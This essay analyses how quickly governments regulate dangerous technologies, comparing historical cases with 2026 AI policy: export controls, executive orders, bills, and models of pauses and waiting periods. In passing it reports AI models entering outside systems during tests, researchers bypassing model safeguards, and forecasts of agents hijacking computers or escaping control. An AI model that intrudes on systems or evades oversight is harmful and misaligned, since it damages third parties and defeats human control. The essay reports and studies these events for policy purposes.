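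The decision on leaded petrol took so long partly because the EPA did not exist until December 1970. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI had to wait for a much larger law. The table leaves out the time it took to notice each problem because that is hard to date. People took about forty years to notice the harm from leaded petrol, while in England in 2020 weak testing hid roughly a week of the coronavirus's spread.

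The stages can overlap. A government can hire inspectors while legislators are still debating, and officials can draft a rule before anyone has decided to pass it.

### Why the prepared draft wins

John Kingdon studied how governments decide to act in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He found three processes that ran largely separately, which he called streams. He had expected officials to identify a problem and then look for a solution.

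In the problem stream, officials notice some conditions and ignore others. They usually notice a condition because a statistic changes, an existing programme fails or an accident happens. In the policy stream, specialists circulate proposals for years, revising and combining them. The proposals that last are usually workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A law becomes likely only when somebody joins all three streams. Kingdon called these people *policy entrepreneurs*. They may be senators, civil servants, lobbyists or academics, and many spend years waiting for an opportunity.

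Policy windows close quickly. The public may feel that the government has dealt with the problem, the news may move on to another story, or a sympathetic minister may leave. Writing a good law usually takes longer than the window stays open, so people who already have a draft have an advantage. They may have written it for another purpose. Kingdon gives the example of urban public transport, which the same advocates promoted first as a solution to traffic jams, then to air pollution and later to oil shortages.

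*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) describes a later American case that follows this pattern. In April 2002, seven months after the 11 September attacks, the Markle Foundation set up a task force on how intelligence agencies could share information. The task force had a blueprint within six months. The 9/11 Commission later included the recommendations in its findings, and they became law. Baird ran the foundation, so she may overstate its influence, but the sequence is what Kingdon would predict.

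The theory is better at explaining laws than predicting them, because people often recognise a policy window only after somebody has used it. The political scientist Gary Mucciaroni also objected in 1992 that the streams are less independent than Kingdon claimed. Politicians' views affect which problems they notice, and specialists drop proposals they think can't pass.

### Chernobyl and thalidomide

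A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Five months later, on 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One obliges a country to warn others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other provides for emergency help.

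After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, government experts drafted two conventions in four weeks that summer, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. They could work so fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. The notification convention also took effect quickly, on 27 October, because it needed only three countries' consent.

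Governments agreed this quickly by leaving out the difficult parts. Countries may report accidents with nuclear weapons but don't have to. The duty to warn applies to a release that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another country, but the convention sets no numerical threshold, so the country that had the accident first judges whether a release qualifies. Neither convention made reactors safer. Governments didn't adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, and it took effect in 1996.

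In the United States, Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in December 1959. His main complaint was high prices. He introduced a bill in April 1961, but by June 1962 a Senate committee had removed much of it. On 15 July *The Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. The Senate passed a strengthened bill by 78 votes to 0 on 23 August, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

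The law only partly addressed the problems the scandal had exposed. Under the old rules, a new drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time, so Kelsey had to keep asking the manufacturer for more data. The new law required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold. But its best-known provision, which made companies prove that their drugs work, had little to do with the scandal, because thalidomide did work as a sedative. The law also left out Kefauver's original plan to lower prices by making companies license their patents.

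Congress also required the FDA to check whether thousands of drugs approved since 1938 were effective, and the agency was still working through them in the early 1980s. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs each year and had cost patients more than it saved them. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in countries without such a law.

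Both measures were fast because most of the drafting was done before the shock. They show how quickly a government can move, but because they are famous for their speed, they don't show how long it usually takes.

### From Mythos to the June order

The events of 2026 are a more recent test of what governments do when a technology becomes visibly dangerous. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it believed could reshape cybersecurity. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. By early June about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations.

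The first government response was an agreement, reported on 5 May, that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let officials test new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). Later that month the White House prepared an executive order, then abruptly postponed it. President Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026), 56 days after the Mythos announcement.

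The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register in 2026, gave agencies 60 days to devise a secret test of how well models can hack. They also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. One clause ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence.

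Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A US company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)).

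This was much faster than any legislation, but it was also crude, because people defending computer systems lost the models along with everyone else. A second letter on 26 June let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after an evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to the Commerce Secretary, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Public access to Fable 5 returned by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

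On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and it received permission for a broad launch by 8 July. The request was voluntary, but a company that has just seen a rival's product disappear has good reason to agree. On the day of the limited release, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the June order an involuntary licensing system in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reached the same conclusion.

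### The summer incidents and Congress

The early measures concerned people who might misuse AI to hack, but the incidents that became public over the summer involved AI models entering outside systems themselves. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called voluntary reporting insufficient and wanted compulsory reporting and powers to respond in place before the next major incident.

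In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Industries rarely ask for restraint, and in Kingdon's terms the problem now had Congress's attention.

Congress also had proposals. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Eleven AI bills passed committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

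Politics was the obstacle to federal AI legislation. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that most members were about to leave Washington until after the November elections. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said AI companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, demanded immediate legislation. The parties also disagreed over whether a federal law should override state laws. Democrats expected to win at least one chamber and seemed ready to wait. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Senator John Kennedy said that passing an AI bill before the elections "would be impossible". His own narrower proposal would have required a "kill switch" controlled by the companies.

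In 1962, Kefauver had one main bill, which had been through years of hearings, and the thalidomide story removed most of the opposition to it. In 2026, there were several bills and no agreement on what they should do. The AI incidents also had not injured children, so refusing to act carried less political risk.

The White House filled part of the gap on 29 September with a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six companies signed (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It had no deadlines until 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the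 companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

By 4 December Congress had three more serious proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast models improve.

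The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most other measures would start 18 months later. Even if Congress had passed the act on 4 December, those measures would have begun in June 2028, 26 months after the Mythos announcement. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January, which may end the deadlock over whether to vote on the act, but a Republican president would still have to sign it.

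### What each route gives up for speed

| Route | Speed in 2026 | Legal basis | What the public can see | What can end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order | 56 days to the order, 60 more to the framework | The president's authority over agencies | The order, but not the framework | A later president |
| Export-control letter | Models offline almost at once | Export law, applied in a new way | No general rule | The department or a court |
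| Voluntary accord | 93 days from signing to the first deadlines | The companies' consent | Commitments and deadlines | A company that changes its mind |
| Act of Congress | None in the 241 days after Mythos | Congress's power to legislate | Bills, debates and votes | Repeal or a court |

The export-control letter was fast because it used an existing law, but it is doubtful that the law allows it. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also found that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

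The fast process was also secretive. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not reveal what it contained or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The threshold that determines which models it covers is classified. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know who the "trusted partners" were. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

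Publishing a hacking test could help attackers or let developers train models to pass it, which is a good reason to keep the test secret but not the basic procedure. Sources told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that the framework excludes open-weight models and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". If this is right, outsiders can't judge whether officials are treating companies equally. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, also objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

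Executive measures are also easy to undo. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in the 2026 order resemble ones in the revoked order, so agencies had to start some of the same work again. The new order also provided no funding. Legislation can last longer. American drug companies still have to prove that their products work, more than sixty years after Congress passed that requirement in response to thalidomide.

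Measures that are easy to reverse have advantages while officials are still learning. The government corrected its export controls in under three weeks, but narrowing the 1984 computer-hacking law took 37 years and a Supreme Court decision. An emergency measure that expires unless Congress confirms it would have some of the speed of an order and the durability of a law.

### Starting earlier or finishing faster

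*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (Kim, 2026) uses a simulation based on the EU's AI Act to compare an earlier start with a faster rollout, for a government that can shorten only one stage. One S-shaped curve represents the spread of AI, and another represents the share of it that rules cover. "Social burden" is the area between the curves while the AI curve is higher, so it reflects both the size of the gap and how long it lasts.

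Kim assumes that AI's spread reaches its halfway point one year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Coverage by rules reaches 10% after *L* years and takes another *D* years to reach 90%. Its halfway point is therefore:

halfway point = L + D/2

Kim uses the dates of the AI Act to set the delay before rollout (*L*) at 1.67 years and the length of the rollout (*D*) at 2 years, so coverage is half complete after 2.67 years. Starting a year earlier brings that point forward by a year and cuts the burden by 64%. Halving the rollout to one year brings it forward by six months and cuts the burden by 30%. Under the same equations, even an instant rollout would cut the burden by only about half.

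The two-to-one advantage comes from the formula rather than from evidence about laws. Kim measures progress at the halfway point of the rollout, so cutting a year from *L* brings that point forward twice as much as cutting a year from *D*. If people were protected only once the rollout was complete, after *L* + *D* years, a year saved at either stage would be worth the same. Kim accepts that the percentages illustrate a structure and do not predict outcomes.

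The model also counts any rule as protection, however badly it fits, and measures AI's effect on society by the growth of computing power. The simulation's starting date is another problem, because the EU had proposed its Act 19 months earlier, though without rules for general-purpose models. The rules for high-risk uses have since been delayed and will now start 40 months after the Act took effect, instead of the 24 that Kim assumed.

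## Is time running out for cheap regulation of frontier AI?

In October 2024 Anthropic called the next eighteen months critical for AI policy and urged governments to act within that period, which ended in April 2026. Most such warnings give no date, so they can't be proven wrong. For example, *The closing window for AI governance*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in about mid-2025, describes the chance to shape AI as rapidly narrowing but doesn't say when it will be gone.

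By then California and New York had passed disclosure laws, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost nine months, but Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. Anthropic was right about the danger, since it announced Claude Mythos Preview about three weeks before the period ended, but it was too pessimistic about politics. Governments paid far more attention to AI after the deadline than before it. In early December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. The industry probably opposed compulsory testing less by then than it had in 2024, although *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Anthropic's latest proposals.

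Several newer warnings have deadlines in 2027. In September, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that without action the odds of the worst outcomes would rise sharply, probably early in the new year. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a possible AI takeover in a similar period. These forecasts of danger don't show that regulation will cost more later. Delay can be disastrous even if it doesn't raise the cost of regulating.

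### From disclosure to slower development

Dario Amodei changed his advice twice in 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* cited the Collingridge dilemma to explain why Anthropic had first supported disclosure laws. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected that AI might one day escape human control or help people make biological weapons. But it didn't know what form these dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have missed them. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety policy, which left out some of the biggest risks, while requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance work.

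By June he thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules, modelled on aviation safety. Outside experts would test the most capable models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He advised against going further for the time being, because stronger measures would be as hard to target in 2026 as compulsory testing had been in 2024.

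Three months later Amodei went further and called for slower development, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He still thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense. In his view, the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. If he is right, a slowdown can come too early as well as too late.

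In November, Amodei (2026) listed five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace overall. He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The head of one of the best-informed companies had found his own earlier proposal inadequate in less than six months. A legislature that had started drafting in June would still have been working on that proposal.

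### Copies that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are the clearest sign that some kinds of regulation are getting harder. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Mythos Preview showed its abilities in April 2026, so on that estimate the rival would match them between August and December. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and no government can withdraw weights once they are published.

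A government that wants to keep a particular ability in few hands therefore has months to act, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass. If the government fails, everyone who runs a computer system must pay to defend it against anybody who can download the model. However, each new ability brings another chance to act, so even if it is too late to restrict last year's hacking skills, there may still be time to restrict next year's.

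Open weights also have powerful defenders. In July 2026 nearly every major technology company signed a letter urging the US government to protect open-source AI, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, OpenAI joined soon after, and Anthropic did not sign. A restriction on open weights would have met less organised resistance before so many companies built products on them.

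The number of developers who can reach a given level of ability is also growing. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for the same result by about two thirds a year. Combined with the four- to fivefold yearly growth in computing power used for training, this increases effective computing power 12- to 15-fold a year. If ability depended only on effective computing power, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would reach today's frontier in about 21 months, provided its computing power grew as fast as the leader's.

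A law that covers a fixed level of ability would have to lower its computing threshold tenfold about every two years as methods improve. Each reduction brings in smaller developers, who are more numerous and less able to afford lawyers and audits. A law that covers only the newest and strongest models avoids this, because few companies can afford to build them. Six companies signed the White House accord in September, few enough for a regulator to deal with.

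Designers of international agreements disagree about how much computing power should trigger restrictions. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. Those four would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 calculations, a thousandfold difference. The strictest would also require licences or monitoring for computing clusters faster than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a rule that would cover many universities and ordinary companies.

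### How long a pause could hold

Some nuclear limits became impossible to check once the decisive tests were over. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) looks for a similar effect in a possible agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. In its example, the follower is six months behind and initially gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as the gap closed.

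Suppose both countries pause, and the follower secretly restarts. The leader can restart too, but only if it discovers the cheating before the follower catches up. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. In the model, computing power doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so after two years the follower's own research would run four times as fast. Ideas would not spread any faster, so the time to catch up would fall from 12 months to 5.7, rather than to 3.

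The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Eventually monitoring costs one of the countries more than it gains from the agreement, and cooperation breaks down. In the example, this happens once the response time drops below 6.9 months.

| Version of the example | How long the pause can hold |
| --- | --- |
| Starting numbers | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 months |
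| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |

The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause of five years, nearly twice as long as the longest in the table. The exact dates mean little, because Gan had to assume what each country would gain from cooperating and how much monitoring would cost. Gan's analysis also measures time from the start of the pause, so it shows why a pause might not last but not whether countries must begin one soon. An agreement that stopped the growth of chip stocks would remove the reason a pause might not last, but it would cost both economies much more.

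Monitoring is expensive today mainly because most of the tools don't exist. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. To enforce a full pause, inspectors must confirm that no computing power is training or improving models. To enforce a delay in using new models for research, they must know which model the researchers are using. Rules that reserve computing power for safety work are even harder to enforce because, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, safety research and research into stronger models can look alike.

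In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier AI deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the same gap in OpenAI's proposed framework. OpenAI had described how federal law should override state laws in far more detail than how risk would be measured or who would assess it. Verified limits on AI development have never been easy to impose, so for this kind of regulation there is no easy period coming to an end. Such limits could become easier to impose if somebody builds the tools.

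### Profits and customers

Frontier AI companies have much more at stake in regulation than they did in 2024. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing to go public, has made a profit for two quarters in a row and tells investors that its potential market is worth $30 trillion. Companies with such prospects can spend heavily on lobbying and elections, but some of the money supports regulation. In June, Anthropic promised substantial funding for its own proposals on testing and job losses. Political spending makes a rule harder to pass when the industry is united against it. The industry is divided on testing, and the groups most likely to lose influence are those that can't match either side's budget.

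Some measures become much more disruptive than others as customers come to depend on AI. In 2025 the language-learning company Duolingo began requiring teams to show that AI could not do a job before they hired a person. A firm that does this for several years may no longer employ anyone who can do the work without AI. Withdrawing a model then interrupts the firm's business, as the American government found when its export controls took two models offline in June 2026.

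Delaying a new model differs from switching off an existing one because customers keep the models they already have. In his paper on allocating computing power, Gan compares two ways a company can free computing power for more safety research: serving its customers less, or slowing its research into stronger models. Once research into stronger models takes more than about 64% of the company's computing power, slowing it costs less, even after counting the delay in better service for customers. At least 73% of one frontier company's spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts for 2026. So dependence has made it expensive to switch models off, but it has probably done little so far to raise the cost of delaying new ones.

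### AI that does AI research

By June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei. Writing code is only part of research, and people disagree about how much the rest has sped up. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but less clear evidence of how it would affect AI's abilities. In November a report by the evaluator METR led many forecasters to expect major changes sooner, though Mowshowitz notes that many people are sceptical.

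If research does speed itself up, regulators will have less time to respond to each advance, just when they need more. In the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, as Gan models it, the first half of the progress towards AI that surpasses human experts takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A government that waited until the halfway point would have about three months to write a rule, pass it and enforce it.

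Automated research also makes it less useful to test models before they are sold. Most existing and proposed tests take place at that stage, but a model can speed up research inside the company for months before anyone outside uses it. Regulators therefore need access to laboratories as well as products. This is more expensive for governments, which must hire people who understand the work, and more intrusive for companies.

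Even so, automated AI research may be the area where acting early requires the least sacrifice. At one extreme, a model would build its successor without human involvement, and the successor would do the same. Amodei judges that no company can do this yet. Limiting that final step now would therefore take little from anyone, as with the restrictions on mirror life. Once a company or country has fully automated its research, it will have a lead that it won't want to give up. There was a similar period before the first decisive tests of the hydrogen bomb and MIRVs, and in both cases it ended without an agreement.

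### The case for more time

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take advanced AI seriously but expect it to change society only as fast as people and organisations adapt. AI might find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless governments reformed them. *AI as Normal Technology*, which two of the three published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, set out the basic view and compared AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, the most serious effects will spread slowly enough for governments to see them and respond.

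Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to doing research by itself. They accept that it has improved rapidly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, but they see a growing gap between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents. The tests used models from around mid-2026, and they plan to repeat them with newer ones. A different result would be one of the better early warnings available.

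They mainly recommend *resilience*, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on keeping models safe or out of the wrong hands. The organisations that used Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software were building resilience. A repaired flaw stays repaired no matter who downloads a hacking model later, so this work does not depend on acting before the technology becomes hard to correct.

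The argument is convincing for harms that need widespread adoption, such as job losses, but weaker for other harms. No organisation had to change its habits before OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face, and an agent that copied itself across the internet could spread without anyone choosing to adopt it. Resilience would still reduce the damage, but software companies and hospitals would have to strengthen their systems before an attack.

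Leicht makes a different case for patience in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*. He expects governments to be much more willing to act once human-level AI is in wide use, and to know much more about what comes next. He thinks most rules written today for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would be poorly suited to it. He would prepare by helping workers through the disruption, giving more countries access to AI and teaching governments how it works. Otherwise, job losses and international tension could leave politicians too angry or frightened to make good decisions. But he assumes that years will pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, and says the argument isn't meant for people who expect a rapid jump. Whether his advice is sound therefore depends on the speed of automated research.

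Waiting can also make regulation cheaper. Researchers now have models that misbehave in ways they can study, which they did not have in 2023. Outside evaluators who spend a year inside Anthropic will probably learn which checks are useless, and a later law could leave those out. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring lets a pause hold 13 months longer. These gains come only if someone does the work in the meantime, so they are a better argument for delaying a detailed rule than for doing nothing.

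### Who gains from a slowdown?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, thinks the alarm serves the companies that raise it. VandeHei and Allen report that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies shape rules to suit themselves. In September he had suggested that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which had helped start the push for new rules, was "orchestrated" (Hallas (2026), *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He says the companies are free to slow down on their own. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin (2026)) reports that he would rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, instead of an approval system. New European liability rules start on 9 December 2026.

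Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture has some basis. Limiting the pace of development tends to keep the leading companies ahead, and Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern may be genuine, but concludes that companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's conclusion. The risk of capture is a good reason for officials to write the rules without copying a company's draft, but a weaker reason to have no rules, because most proposals cover only the largest developers and would spare the small rivals that capture usually hurts.

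Governments can adopt liability rules at any time, but the rules work only if courts can trace the harm to a product and the company can pay. The hijacking of computers across the internet, Amodei's example, could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which few companies could cover.

Competition with China is a stronger argument against acting alone. A country that slows its own companies may lose its lead to one that does not. In Gan's example, the leader could stop for up to 12 months before its rival caught up. Two domestic rules, a monthly limit on risk and a delay in using new models for research, lowered the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raised the chance of one worldwide. They slowed the leader late in the process, when the rival could catch up with very capable and less safe models. Rules that set minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety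 research spread the delay more evenly.

VandeHei argues that the United States should negotiate now, while it leads, because it may never have more influence over an agreement. But countries agreed to nuclear arms limits more readily after their forces had become roughly equal, which suggests that an AI agreement may be easier to reach later. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, however, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries may therefore become more willing to agree as an agreement becomes harder to enforce. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a measure that costs little and doesn't commit either side to slowing down.

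### What six weeks buys

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is about six weeks, and other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the effect for the AI Futures Project. In the median result, dangerous abilities would arrive two to three days later, which he thinks slightly underestimates the delay.

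Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model to improve future models for 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 or 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model to estimate how much these waiting periods would delay ASI.

| Measure | AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
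| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later, for 60–90 days | 3.5 to 5 months later, for 60–90 days | 126 days later |

A wait delays progress only a little because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to make AI safer. If longer waits delayed progress at the same rate as a 60-day wait, gaining one year would take a wait of nearly six months. The wait needed is probably longer, because each additional day of waiting adds less delay than the one before.

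In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He would stop the car instead. Lifland is more positive about the promise because it gives companies practice at a method that a government could later strengthen.

The bigger dispute is over how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland believes that very low risk would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate.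 If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the competition permitted. All these estimates come from one group's model of how AI will speed up its own development, so they would change a great deal if that model is wrong. They are still useful for comparing measures, because the same assumptions apply to all of them.

### Which chances are passing

| Measure | What makes it harder | Is the chance passing? |
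| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping a dangerous ability in few hands | Open-weight models that match it | Yes, within months of each advance |
| Limiting AI that improves AI | The lead that full automation would give | Probably, if full automation is close |
| A verified pause between the United States and China | Growing chip stocks and a narrowing gap | Perhaps, but better monitoring would help |
| Protecting a model from theft | A stolen copy is permanent | Separately for each model |
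| Testing, audits and incident reports | Faster development and secret internal use | No, and better tests may lower the cost |
| Liability for harm | Harm that courts can't trace | No |
| Resilience | Little, but the work takes years | No, though people stay exposed until it is done |

A measure can be urgent even if it will be just as easy to adopt later. A legislature can require incident reports as easily in 2028 as in 2026, for example, but nobody can collect the reports that companies didn't write in the meantime. If limited political attention allows a legislature to pass only one law soon, it would do better to use that law for something it can't do later, and to leave a detailed testing standard to an agency that can revise it.

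Of the measures in the table, a limit on AI that improves AI perhaps has the strongest case for early action. It would apply to only a few companies and to a step that none of them has taken, and it would be much harder to impose afterwards. Officials also know less about this measure than about the others, because nobody has agreed where ordinary help with coding ends and dangerous automation begins. The SAFE AI Act would allow limits on the pace of improvement, but most of its provisions would not start for 18 months, which is as long as the AI Futures Project's whole scenario.
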